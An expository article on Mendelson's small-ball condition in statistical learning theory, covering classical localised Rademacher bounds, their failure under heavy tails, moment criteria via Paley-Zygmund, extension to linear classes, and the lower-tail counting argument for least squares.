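# The small-ball condition in learning theory and its use for neural network generalisation bounds

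## What problem was the small-ball condition meant to solve?

The small-ball condition is an assumption about data in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to a sample will do on new cases. Older theory gave excellent error bounds, but under assumptions that rule out much of ordinary statistics. Shahar Mendelson (2014) introduced the condition in *Learning without Concentration* to prove error bounds for least squares over a class of functions without the usual requirement that the data be bounded.

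### The regression problem

The data are pairs $(X, Y)$. Say $X$ lists $d$ measurements of a house and $Y$ is its price. A learner fixes a class $F$ of functions, for instance all linear functions of the measurements, and wants the member that predicts $Y$ best. Under the squared loss, predicting $f(X)$ when the truth is $Y$ costs $(f(X)-Y)^2$, and the mean of this cost over the whole distribution is the risk of $f$. Write $f^*$ for the function in $F$ with the smallest risk. The learner cannot compute $f^*$, since the distribution is unknown, and has only $N$ independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ to go on. The obvious substitute is to choose the function $\hat f$ in $F$ that minimises the average loss on the sample,

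$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (f(X_i)-Y_i)^2 .$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The noise, $\xi = f^*(X) - Y$, is what $f^*$ leaves unexplained. The name fits best when $Y = f_0(X) + W$, where $f_0$ is in $F$ and $W$ is an independent measurement error with mean zero, because then $f^* = f_0$ and $\xi = -W$. But $F$ need not contain the true relationship. For example, if prices curve upwards with floor area and $F$ contains only straight lines, $\xi$ also includes the curvature.

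There are two ways to score $\hat f$. The estimation error is the squared distance $\|\hat f - f^*\|^2$, where $\|h\|$, the $L_2$ norm, is the square root of the mean of $h(X)^2$. The prediction error, or excess risk, is the risk of $\hat f$ minus the risk of $f^*$. Expanding the squares connects them. For any $f$, put $h = f - f^*$, so that $f(X) - Y = h(X) + \xi$. The excess loss on a single pair, which is the loss of $f$ minus the loss of $f^*$, is then

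$$\mathcal{L}_f = (h(X)+\xi)^2 - \xi^2 = h(X)^2 + 2\xi\,h(X),$$

so the excess risk equals $\|f-f^*\|^2$ plus twice the mean of $\xi(f-f^*)(X)$. Suppose now that $F$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Then the second term cannot be negative: if it were, a small step from $f^*$ towards $f$ would stay inside the class and lower the risk, and $f^*$ would not be the minimiser. In a convex class, therefore, the estimation error never exceeds the prediction error, and a bound on the second serves for both.

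### How large is a class?

ERM chooses $\hat f$ so that its average loss on the sample is no larger than that of $f^*$. It goes badly wrong only when $\hat f$ is far from $f^*$, in which case the sample average of $\mathcal{L}_{\hat f}$ is zero or less while its true mean is positive. For one function fixed in advance, the law of large numbers quickly makes such a discrepancy unlikely as the sample grows. But the class usually contains infinitely many functions, and minimisation tends to pick those on which the sample is least representative. A useful theorem therefore has to cover every function in the class at once, so it must account for how rich the class is.

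The standard measure of richness is the Rademacher average. Attach to each sample point a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of everything else, and take

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varepsilon_i f(X_i)\right| .$$

The signs are random, so the quantity measures how well the best-fitting function in the class can match noise. If $F$ contains every function with values in $[-1,1]$ and the sample points are distinct, some function matches all the signs, and the average is 1 for any sample size. If $F$ contains only one function $f$, the average is at most $\|f\|/\sqrt N$.

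An argument called symmetrisation connects Rademacher averages to learning. It replaces the true mean of each function with the function's average over a second, independent sample. Swapping a point in the first sample with its counterpart in the second leaves the joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of that pair's contribution, so random signs can be inserted without changing the expectation. The expected largest gap between true and sample means over the class is therefore at most twice the Rademacher average.

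Used on the whole class, this gives disappointing rates. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, pointed out that the global average never yields an error bound better than about $1/\sqrt N$, because it counts functions that ERM will almost certainly not choose. Their remedy was to count only the functions near the best one. In the present setting the localised average is

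$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F,\ \|f-f^*\|\le r}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varepsilon_i (f-f^*)(X_i)\right| .$$

For example, let $F$ consist of the linear functions $x \mapsto \langle t, x\rangle$ for $t$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and suppose the coordinates of $X$ are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The $L_2$ norm of such a function is then the length of $t$. The supremum over all differences of length at most $r$ is $r$ times the length of the vector $\frac1N\sum \varepsilon_i X_i$, whose squared length has mean $d/N$. Hence $R(r) \le r\sqrt{d/N}$, and the average shrinks in proportion to the radius. With $d = 10$ and $N = 10{,}000$, it is at most about 0.03 at radius 1 and about 0.001 at radius 0.03.

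### The classical theorem

How small a radius can one justify? In a convex class a function at distance $r$ from $f^*$ has an excess risk of at least $r^2$. If the random oscillations at that distance stay well below $r^2$, the sample will still show the function to be worse than $f^*$, and ERM will not select it. This suggests looking for the distance at which the two balance. For a constant $\gamma > 0$, set

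$$k^*(\gamma) = \inf\{r>0 : R(r) \le \gamma r^2\}.$$

Theorists call such a quantity a fixed point. In the linear example $k^*(\gamma)$ is at most $\gamma^{-1}\sqrt{d/N}$.

The theorem that Mendelson took as his starting point, and which goes back to the work of Bartlett and colleagues, runs as follows. Let $F$ be a closed, convex class whose functions take values in $[-1,1]$, and let $Y$ take values in $[-1,1]$ as well. Then there are absolute constants $c_0, c_1, c_2$ such that for every $t>0$, with probability at least $1 - c_0e^{-t}$,

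$$\|\hat f - f^*\|^2 \le c_1\max\left\{k^*(c_2)^2,\ \frac tN\right\}.$$

For a linear class that meets the assumptions, the bound is of order $d/N$ once the sample is large. This is a fast rate, falling like $1/N$ where the global method gives $1/\sqrt N$, and the probability of failure falls exponentially in $t$. The constants can be large. Bartlett and colleagues had a factor of 705 in their version for the excess risk, and remarked that there was no reason to think it optimal. Still, the approach was very successful at describing how error depends on the sample and the class, and it remains standard. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) derives ERM rates using the same sequence of a basic inequality, a local concentration bound and a fixed point.

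The proof, given in an appendix to *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (Mendelson, 2014), shows where boundedness is used. It sorts the functions into layers whose excess risk lies between $u$ and $2u$, with $u$ doubling from one layer to the next. If every sample average of $\mathcal{L}_f$ in a layer lies within $u/2$ of its true mean, all those averages are positive, and $\hat f$ cannot belong to that layer. Proving this for every layer beyond a certain point takes two tools.

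One step that needs boundedness is contraction. The proof produces a Rademacher average of the excess losses $\mathcal{L}_f$, which involve squares and the unknown $Y$, whereas $k^*$ involves only the differences $f - f^*$. A theorem of Ledoux and Talagrand makes it possible to pass from one to the other. If a function has slope at most $L$, applying it to every member of a class multiplies the Rademacher average by at most a constant times $L$. The squared loss $t^2$ has slope $2|t|$. When $f(X)$ and $Y$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, the difference $f(X) - Y$ lies in $[-2,2]$, so the slope is at most 4. Without a bound on this difference, the slope is unbounded and the step fails.

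The other tool is concentration, which here means that a random quantity lies close to its expected value with high probability. Talagrand's inequality, in a form due to Bousquet, concerns the largest signed average over a class $H$. For every $x>0$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, that largest average is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_i h(X_i)\right| + \sigma\sqrt{\frac xN} + b\,\frac xN ,$$

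where $\sigma$ is the largest $L_2$ norm in the class and $b$ the largest absolute value that any of its functions takes. Localisation makes $\sigma$ small. Because the loss has slope at most 4, the mean of $\mathcal{L}_f^2$ is at most $16\|f-f^*\|^2$, hence at most 16 times the excess risk, so the layers near $f^*$ also have small variance. That is the source of the fast rate. Nothing comparable controls $b$, though, and if $b$ is infinite the inequality is empty.

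### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed data cause a real difficulty, even though every data set is finite and has a largest entry, and a single variable is enough to show it. A variable is heavy-tailed if the probability that it takes large values falls slowly, for example as a power of the size. Suppose $\Pr(|Z|>t) = t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, which makes the mean of $Z^2$ equal to 3. Then $|Z|$ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws, while a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance 3 exceeds 10 in absolute value about once in a hundred million. Among $N = 10{,}000$ draws, the largest absolute value is typically around 22, against 7 for the Gaussian. With probability about $1/\sqrt N$, or one in a hundred, some single $Z_i^2$ exceeds $N$ and adds more than 1 to the sample average of the squares, which should be near 3. The probability of a bad average therefore falls only as a power of $N$, and no proof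 technique can give the exponentially small failure probability that the classical argument uses.

Bartlett and colleagues mention the usual way to extend the bounded theory to unbounded targets, which is to cut the values off at a threshold $b$ and bound the probability of exceeding it. Applying the theorem then requires rescaling the problem by $b$, and undoing the rescaling multiplies the squared error by $b^2$. The size of this factor depends on the tail. For Gaussian noise, a threshold near the largest observation makes $b^2$ grow only like $\log N$, which is tolerable. For noise distributed like the variable $Z$ above, $b^2$ grows like $N^{2/3}$, so a bound of $d/N$ becomes $d/N^{1/3}$, which is worse than the slow rate that localisation was supposed to improve on.

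Another relaxation assumes that a single well-behaved function, called an envelope, bounds the absolute values of all the functions in the class. Mendelson saw little value in this, because an envelope confines the peaks of every function to one fixed region, and a simple truncation then reduces the problem to the bounded case. Two-sided estimates do hold if the tails of the functions and of the noise decay as fast as Gaussian tails, but this is still a strong assumption.

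More recent work has weakened the assumption further for global bounds. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) gives a uniform risk bound for nonnegative losses that requires their second moment, rather than their size, to be bounded. It uses the ordinary sample mean without truncation. Like the older bounds, it depends on the Rademacher average of the whole loss class, so it does not provide the localisation that gives fast rates.

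### What the theorem leaves out

Mendelson listed problems that the theorem does not cover. The first is regression with Gaussian noise, $Y = f_0(X)+W$ with $W$ normal, which he called "arguably the most basic statistical problem". A normal variable exceeds any given bound with positive probability, so the theorem does not apply, whatever the function class. The truncation argument suggests that one can fix this defect with a modest trade-off.

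Excluding heavy-tailed noise is a more serious limitation, and it was not specific to the Rademacher approach. According to *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), early work on least-squares rates typically assumed light-tailed noise that was independent of the inputs. A better analysis can establish what ERM achieves with heavy-tailed data, but it cannot make ERM the best choice. Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, stress that ERM is far from optimal in heavy-tailed problems, where more elaborate procedures do much better, and *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) likewise describes least squares as potentially "highly suboptimal" there.

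Removing the noise does not help either. Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and $F$ any class of linear functions. Each $\langle t, X\rangle$ with $t\ne0$ is a normal variable and therefore unbounded, so the theorem does not cover linear regression on Gaussian inputs, whatever the target. Truncation loosens the error bound even though the tails are light. The largest value that a linear function with $\|t\|\le1$ can take at $X$ is the length of $X$, which is about $\sqrt d$, and rescaling by that amount multiplies the bound by $d$.

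The last defect appears even when every assumption holds. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, the linear class is restricted to vectors $t$ short enough to keep all predictions within $[-1,1]$, and there is no noise, so $Y = \langle t^*, X\rangle$. Once $N \ge d$, the sample gives $d$ independent linear equations for the $d$ unknown coordinates of $t^*$, so ERM recovers $t^*$ and has zero error. The classical bound is still of order $d/N$ for large $N$. With independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal rate is of order $\sigma^2d/N$, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ a bound of order $d/N$ is a hundred times too large, ignoring constants. Mendelson found the same insensitivity to the noise level in a sparse regression problem with bounded data.

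The excess loss contains the product $\xi(f-f^*)(X)$, which is small when the noise is small. The contraction step replaces the slope of the loss at each sample point by its largest possible value over the whole range, so the actual size of $\xi$ drops out of the calculation, and sharpening the later steps cannot recover it. Instead, $k^*$ contains the correlation of the class with random signs, a generic noise that always has size 1.

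Mendelson concluded from this that a substantial improvement would require giving up the entire framework of concentration and contraction. That was somewhat too strong. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, agree that the traditional local analysis is unsuitable for unbounded regression and does not adapt to the noise level, but they recover rates like Mendelson's by applying ordinary two-sided concentration to suitably truncated functions. They still assume his small-ball condition, which ensures that enough of each function remains after truncation.

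Mendelson's small-ball condition is an assumption about the data for cases where the sample averages of the squares may be far from their means. It requires constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$ above 0 such that every difference $h$ of two functions in the class satisfies $\Pr(|h(X)| \ge \kappa\|h\|) \ge \theta$.

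## What does the condition ask of a data distribution?

For a set $H$ of functions of $X$, Mendelson wrote

$$Q_H(\kappa) = \inf_{h\in H}\Pr\big(|h(X)|\ge \kappa\|h\|\big),$$

the smallest probability, over the whole set, with which a function reaches the fraction $\kappa$ of its own $L_2$ norm. In this notation the small-ball condition on a class $F$ is $Q_{F-F}(\kappa)\ge\theta$, where $F-F$ is the set of differences.

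If the condition holds with $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.2$, two predictors of house prices that differ by €10,000 in root mean square must differ by at least €5,000 on at least a fifth of houses. The condition therefore rules out two predictors that agree on almost every house but differ enormously on a few mansions.

### Reading the definition

The definition is scale-free. Multiplying $h$ by ten multiplies both $|h(X)|$ and $\kappa\|h\|$ by ten, so the probability stays the same. Neither the units of measurement nor the size of the coefficients matters. For example, linear functions with coefficient vectors of length at most 1 have the same constants as the class of all linear functions. Mendelson chose the $L_2$ norm because the proofs rely on many of the sample values $|h(X_i)|$ being of the order of $\|h\|$. He noted that other norms would also work, even for variables without any moments.

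The condition concerns differences because we must use the sample to distinguish each $f$ from $f^*$, without knowing in advance which member of the class $f^*$ is. The behaviour of the individual functions is irrelevant. For example, let $f$ be the constant 1, and let $g$ equal 1 except on an event of probability 0.001, where it equals 2. Both functions always exceed half their norm, but $g-f$ is non-zero only with probability 0.001, so a class that contains both has $\theta\le0.001$. For the class of all linear functions, a condition on differences is the same as a condition on individual functions, because the difference of two linear functions is also linear.

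The condition does not involve the target $Y$, so it puts no restriction on the noise. It depends on both the distribution of $X$ and the function class. Gaussian inputs satisfy it for linear functions, as a calculation below shows, but not for a class that contains indicators of arbitrarily rare events. The
statement "the data satisfy the small-ball condition" is therefore incomplete unless the class is specified. Authors who say it of a random vector usually have linear functions in mind.

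The small-ball condition places no restriction on the data distribution for a single function $h$. If $\kappa<1$ and $|h(X)|$ were below $\kappa\|h\|$ with probability 1, the mean of $h(X)^2$ would be less than $\|h\|^2$, which is impossible because $\|h\|^2$ is that mean. The condition is restrictive because the same pair of constants must work for every function in the class. *Regularization and the small-ball method II* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2018) describes the condition as a uniform version of identifiability. Identifiability requires any two distinct functions in the class to differ with positive probability.

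For linear functions in a fixed dimension $d$, the uniform version follows from the plain one. Suppose $X$ has finite second moments and no nonzero linear function of $X$ vanishes with probability 1. Then for any $\kappa<1$ and every direction $t$, $|\langle t,X\rangle|$ exceeds $\kappa$ times its $L_2$ norm with positive probability. This probability cannot be much smaller for directions close to $t$ than for $t$, and the sphere of directions is closed and bounded, so the probability has a positive minimum over the sphere. Mendelson called the condition "almost universally satisfied", which is true in this setting. But the minimum may be tiny and may shrink as $d$ grows, so it matters how large a distribution's constants are and whether they depend on the dimension.

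### Two meanings of "small ball"

Probabilists use the term small-ball probability for the chance that a random quantity lands within a small distance of a given point. On the real line the ball is a short interval. Written the other way round, Mendelson's condition reads

$$\Pr\big(|h(X)|<\kappa\|h\|\big)\le 1-\theta,$$

so the ball in question is the interval of radius $\kappa\|h\|$ around 0, and its probability must stay below 1 by a fixed margin. *Extending the scope of the small-ball method*, a paper from 2017 of that title, stresses how little this implies: $h$ does not put too much weight near 0, but its tail may be so heavy that no moment beyond the second exists.

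Other authors give the name to a much stronger property. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with random parameters, among them the biases, which are constants added inside each unit. They say that a bias $b$ has a small-ball property with constant $C$ if

$$\Pr\big(b\in(s-\varepsilon,s+\varepsilon)\big)\le C\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \varepsilon>0,$$

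which is equivalent to $b$ having a density no larger than $C/2$. This bound covers every centre and every radius, and it forces the probability to vanish with the radius. A random sign shows the gap between the two notions. It always equals its norm in absolute value, so it satisfies Mendelson's condition with $\kappa=\theta=1$, the best constants possible at that level. It has no density, so it fails the other property for every $C$.

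*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) uses a version between these two. We can rescale $X$ so that its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. For a vector $t$ of length 1, $|\langle t,X\rangle|$ is the distance from $X$ to the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to $t$. Mendelson's condition limits the chance that $X$ lies within one fixed distance $\kappa$ of any such hyperplane. The 2019 paper requires a bound at every distance, however small, because it studies the average error of least squares, which is infinite if the sample can fail to determine the coefficients. Vectors of independent random signs satisfy Mendelson's condition but fail this stronger one in two or more dimensions, since $x_1-x_2$ is 0 half the time. The "weak small ball assumption" in *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) is another condition, which applies to subspaces of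 every dimension from 1 to one less than that of the whole space.

Even papers that mean Mendelson's condition do not all use the same norm. *II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) compares $|\langle t,X\rangle|$ with the length of $t$ instead of the $L_2$ norm of the function. The two norms agree when the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, but otherwise the comparisons can give very different results. For example, if a Gaussian coordinate has standard deviation 0.01, its absolute value almost never reaches half the length of its coefficient vector, but exceeds half its own $L_2$ norm most of the time.

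### Moments that suffice

Checking the condition directly means computing a probability for every difference in the class. Comparing moments is usually easier, and the tool is the Paley–Zygmund inequality. Let $Z\ge0$ have a finite mean square and let $0\le u\le1$. Split the mean of $Z$ at the level $u\,\mathbb{E}Z$. The values below that level contribute at most $u\,\mathbb{E}Z$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the rest contribute at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}Z^2}\sqrt{\Pr(Z\ge u\,\mathbb{E}Z)}$. Rearranging gives

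$$\Pr(Z\ge u\,\mathbb{E}Z)\ \ge\ (1-u)^2\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}Z)^2}{\mathbb{E}Z^2}.$$

Write $\|h\|_1$ for the mean of $|h(X)|$, and suppose there is a constant $A$ with $\|h\|\le A\|h\|_1$ for every difference $h$. Applying the inequality to $Z=|h(X)|$ with $u=1/2$ shows that $|h(X)|$ is at least $\|h\|_1/2$, and hence at least $\|h\|/(2A)$, with probability at least $1/(4A^2)$. The class therefore satisfies the condition with

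$$\kappa=\frac1{2A},\qquad \theta=\frac1{4A^2}.$$

The first half of a lemma in Mendelson's paper is that the small-ball condition holds when the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms are comparable. The converse also holds. If $|h(X)|\ge\kappa\|h\|$ with probability at least $\theta$, then $\|h\|_1\ge\kappa\theta\|h\|$. So the small-ball condition is the same assumption as comparable $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms, up to the values of the constants.

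The second half of the lemma uses a higher moment. Let $\|h\|_p$ be the $p$-th root of the mean of $|h(X)|^p$, and suppose that $\|h\|_p\le B\|h\|$ for some $p>2$ and every difference $h$. For $p=4$, put $Z=h(X)^2$ and $u=\kappa^2$ in the Paley–Zygmund inequality. The ratio on the right is at least $1/B^4$, which gives $\theta\ge(1-\kappa^2)^2/B^4$. For other values of $p$, the same split works with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz:

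$$\|h\|^2\le\kappa^2\|h\|^2+\|h\|_p^2\,\Pr\big(|h(X)|\ge\kappa\|h\|\big)^{1-2/p}.$$

Solving for the probability yields Mendelson's formula,

$$\Pr\big(|h(X)|\ge\kappa\|h\|\big)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{1-\kappa^2}{B^2}\right)^{p/(p-2)},\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

The hypothesis bounds a ratio of norms. *Extending the scope of the small-ball method* notes that a class can fail the condition even when it is bounded in $L_p$, so a fixed bound on $\|h\|_p$ alone is not enough. For example, the indicator of an event has $L_p$ norms of at most 1, however rare the event is.

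For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, the moment argument gives a lower bound on $\theta$ well below the true value. If $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero, every $\langle t,X\rangle$ divided by its norm is a standard normal variable, whatever the covariance and the dimension. Its mean fourth power is 3. At $\kappa=1/2$ the bound with $p=4$ is $\theta\ge(3/4)^2/3=0.1875$, while the true value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, about 0.617. Taking $p=3$ or $p=6$ gives slightly smaller bounds, 0.166 and 0.168. The bound is good enough for a proof that only needs $\theta$ to be a positive constant, and Paley–Zygmund is still the usual way to get one. Tropp (2014) listed it as a standard step in his exposition of the method, *Convex Recovery of a Structured Signal from Independent Random Linear Measurements*, and *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed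 Quadratic Sampling* (2026) still uses it.

The same calculation for other single variables, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, shows how having heavy tails differs from what the condition measures, which is the probability that the variable's absolute value is at least $\kappa$. All entries use $\kappa=1/2$.

| Variable | Mean fourth power | Bound on $\theta$ from $p=4$ | True $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
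| Random sign | 1 | 0.563 | 1 |
| Uniform on an interval | 1.8 | 0.313 | 0.711 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.188 | 0.617 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 0.063 | 0.547 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | none | 0.450 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise ±10 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The tail probability of the Student t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom decays like $t^{-\nu}$, so only its moments of order below $\nu$ are finite. With $\nu=3$ the fourth moment is infinite, and the bound with $p=4$ is vacuous. Taking $p=2.5$ gives a positive bound, but only about 0.012. Comparing the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms gives a better one. The ratio of the $L_2$ norm to the $L_1$ norm is $A=\pi/2$, which gives $\kappa=1/\pi\approx0.32$ and $\theta=1/\pi^2\approx0.10$. The true probability that the variable is at least $\kappa$ times its $L_2$ norm in absolute value is 0.62.

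The bounded variable in the last row does far worse than the Student t with an infinite fourth moment, because its norm comes entirely from values that occur once in a hundred draws. Very heavy tails can have the same effect. As $\nu$ falls towards 2, increasingly rare values make the variance grow without limit, and ordinary draws become small relative to the norm. The probability of exceeding half the norm is about 0.14 at $\nu=2.1$, and it tends to 0 as $\nu$ approaches 2. Every Student distribution with $\nu>2$ satisfies the condition, but no single pair of constants works for all of them.

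### From single coordinates to vectors

For a linear class on $\mathbb{R}^d$, the bound must hold for every combination $\langle t,X\rangle=\sum t_ix_i$, while assumptions about data usually concern the separate coordinates $x_i$. Getting from the coordinates to their combinations is simplest if $X$ is unconditional, meaning that changing the sign of any set of coordinates leaves its distribution unchanged. Independent symmetric coordinates have this property, but so can coordinates whose absolute values depend on one another. If each coordinate also has variance 1, the $L_2$ norm of $\langle t,X\rangle$ is the length $|t|$, because the symmetry makes the coordinates uncorrelated.

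Since signs do not matter, one may multiply each $x_i$ by an independent random sign $\varepsilon_i$. Khintchine's inequality states that for fixed numbers $a_i$ the mean of $|\sum\varepsilon_ia_i|$ is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the length of the vector $a$. Apply it with $a_i=t_ix_i$, holding $X$ fixed, and then average over $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}|\langle t,X\rangle|\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_i t_i^2x_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\Big(\sum_i t_i^2(\mathbb{E}|x_i|)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

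The second inequality holds because the average length of a random vector is at least the length of its average. If every coordinate satisfies the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa_0$ and $\theta_0$, then $\mathbb{E}|x_i|\ge\kappa_0\theta_0$, and the $L_1$ norm of $\langle t,X\rangle$ is at least $\kappa_0\theta_0|t|/\sqrt2$. The $L_1$ criterion therefore applies to every direction with the same constant $A=\sqrt2/(\kappa_0\theta_0)$, which does not depend on $d$. Mendelson proved this implication by discarding the small coordinates and applying Paley–Zygmund to the rest. The shorter argument here follows a remark by Tropp about bounded entries, but this step does not use boundedness.

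For independent Student coordinates with $\nu=3$, scaled to variance 1, $\mathbb{E}|x_i|=2/\pi$. Hence $A=\pi/\sqrt2$, and every linear function in every dimension satisfies the condition with $\kappa\approx0.225$ and $\theta\approx0.05$. Judging by the table, these constants are pessimistic. Exact constants are available for a different kind of Student vector, formed by dividing a whole Gaussian vector by one random factor, so that all its coordinates become large together. Each linear function then has the same Student distribution up to scale, so for $\nu=3$ the constants are $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.450$ in every direction.

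Higher moments pass to linear functions too. Suppose $\|x_i\|_p\le B$ for each coordinate and some $p>2$. The upper half of Khintchine's inequality bounds the $p$-th moment of $\sum\varepsilon_it_ix_i$, for fixed $X$, by that of $c\sqrt p\,(\sum t_i^2x_i^2)^{1/2}$, where $c$ is an absolute constant. When $|t|=1$ the weights $t_i^2$ add up to 1, so $\sum t_i^2x_i^2$ is a weighted average of the squares, and its $L_{p/2}$ norm is at most the largest $L_{p/2}$ norm among them, which is at most $B^2$. It follows that

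$$\|\langle t,X\rangle\|_p\ \le\ c\sqrt p\,B\,\|\langle t,X\rangle\|,$$

again without any dependence on $d$. For independent coordinates with mean 0 and $p=4$ one can do the sum exactly. If each coordinate has mean fourth power $K$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\langle t,X\rangle^4=3|t|^4+(K-3)\sum_i t_i^4\ \le\ \max(3,K)\,|t|^4 .$$

Student coordinates with 5 degrees of freedom have $K=9$, so at $\kappa=1/2$ all their linear functions satisfy the condition with $\theta\ge0.0625$. This calculation does not require symmetry, and the general bounds also extend to asymmetric independent coordinates with mean 0, but with worse constants.

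### Rare coordinates and many directions

These results all assume that each coordinate is well behaved. If $x_1$ is instead non-zero only with probability $p$, the linear function that returns this coordinate is 0 the rest of the time, so no choice of $\kappa$ can give a $\theta$ above $p$. Such coordinates are common, for example a yes-or-no entry for a feature that one house in ten thousand has. The classical theory handles them easily because they are bounded, so the small-ball condition does not simply relax boundedness.

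Matrix completion, the task of reconstructing a matrix from a random sample of its entries, is an extreme case. Each observation reveals one entry, so if the matrix has a million entries and they are sampled uniformly, the function that reads off a particular entry is non-zero on average once in a million draws. For this reason, Tropp warned that the method tolerates heavy tails but not distributions that are too "spiky". Occasional spikes do no harm, however, if the ordinary values contribute a fair share of the norm. *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width* (2026) cites a spiky construction by Lecué and Mendelson that satisfies the condition uniformly because its fourth moments stay bounded.

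A distribution can satisfy the condition with good constants in every direction and still produce samples on which some linear functions are zero or nearly zero at every point. In *Small-Ball Marginals Do Not Control Restricted Eigenvalues by Euclidean Gaussian Width*, Zhao (2026) constructed, for each sample size $N$, a heavy-tailed vector in dimension $4^N+1$ such that every linear function exceeds $1/\sqrt2$ times the length of its coefficient vector with probability at least $1/12$. Zhao also found a set of directions whose Gaussian width is below 2. This standard measure of size is the expected largest value of $\langle g,u\rangle$ over directions $u$ in the set, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector. For comparison, when $N=10$ the dimension is 1,048,577 and the set of all directions has a width of about 1,024. Yet with probability at least $1-\exp(-2^N)$, Zhao's small set contains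 directions on which the sum of squares over all $N$ sample points is 0 or arbitrarily close to it. For any fixed direction, a large sample is very likely to include points where the linear function is not small, but a large enough collection of directions can still contain one for which the sample has no such points. A bound for a whole class therefore needs, besides $\kappa$ and $\theta$, a measure of the size of the class that takes the distribution of $X$ into account, such as the Rademacher average.

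## How can it replace concentration?

ERM prefers a function $f$ to $f^*$ only if the sample average of the excess loss is zero or negative. With $h=f-f^*$, that average is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(X_i)^2+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,h(X_i).$$

The first sum is never negative, so if a few extreme observations make it far too large, the only effect is that ERM is less likely to choose $f$. An error in this sum is a problem only when it makes the sum far too small. The classical proof controls deviations in both directions, and it needs bounded data largely to rule out sums that are far too large.

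### One large observation

Mendelson illustrated the difference with a single random variable. Fix $N\ge100$ and let $|Z|=2\sqrt N$ with probability $1/N^2$ and $|Z|=1$ otherwise. The mean of $Z^2$ is $1+4/N-1/N^2$, barely above 1. The mean of $Z^4$ is just under 17 for every such $N$, so $Z$ is not especially heavy-tailed by the standards of the previous section.

In a sample of $N$ copies, one has size $2\sqrt N$ with probability about $1/N$. Its square adds 4 to the sample average of the $Z_i^2$, raising it from 1 to about 5. For $N=10{,}000$ this happens in roughly one sample out of 10,000, which is far too often for a classical two-sided bound. But every $Z_i^2$ is at least 1, so the average is always at least 1, which is more than half its mean.

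A looser upper bound does not help. Mendelson (2017) remarked in *Extending the small-ball method* that a function of norm 1 can have a sample average of squares above $N$ with probability of order $1/N$. In a similar example, $|h|$ equals $N/\sqrt2$ with probability $1/N^2$ and $1/\sqrt2$ otherwise. The norm is almost exactly 1, and a single large value in the sample lifts the average of squares above $N/2$. Yet $|h|$ always exceeds 0.7 times its norm, so $h$ satisfies the small-ball condition with $\kappa=0.7$ and $\theta=1$, the largest possible $\theta$. The condition therefore gives no useful upper bound on the sample average.

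### Counting for one function

One observation can push an average of squares up without limit, but to pull it far down takes a great many small observations at once. Counting makes this precise. Suppose $\Pr(|h(X)|\ge\kappa\|h\|)\ge\theta$, and call a sample point a hit if $|h(X_i)|\ge\kappa\|h\|$. The points are independent, so the number of hits has a binomial distribution with mean at least $\theta N$. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on binomial tails, there are fewer than $\theta N/2$ hits with probability at most $e^{-\theta N/8}$. Otherwise, dropping every term that is not a hit gives

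$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(X_i)^2\ \ge\ \frac{\theta}{2}\,\kappa^2\|h\|^2 .$$

For Gaussian inputs, the fourth-moment argument gives $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.1875$. With these values and $N=1{,}000$, the sample average is at least 2.3% of its true mean, except with probability less than $10^{-10}$. The lower bound itself requires no moment beyond the second, which appears only in $\|h\|$. The bound is also robust to lost data, since removing any $\theta N/4$ points leaves at least $\theta N/4$ hits.

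### From one function to a class

For a finite class of $M$ functions, the failure probabilities sum to at most $Me^{-\theta N/8}$, which is small as long as $\log M$ is well below $\theta N/8$. This bound is useless for an infinite class because it becomes infinite.

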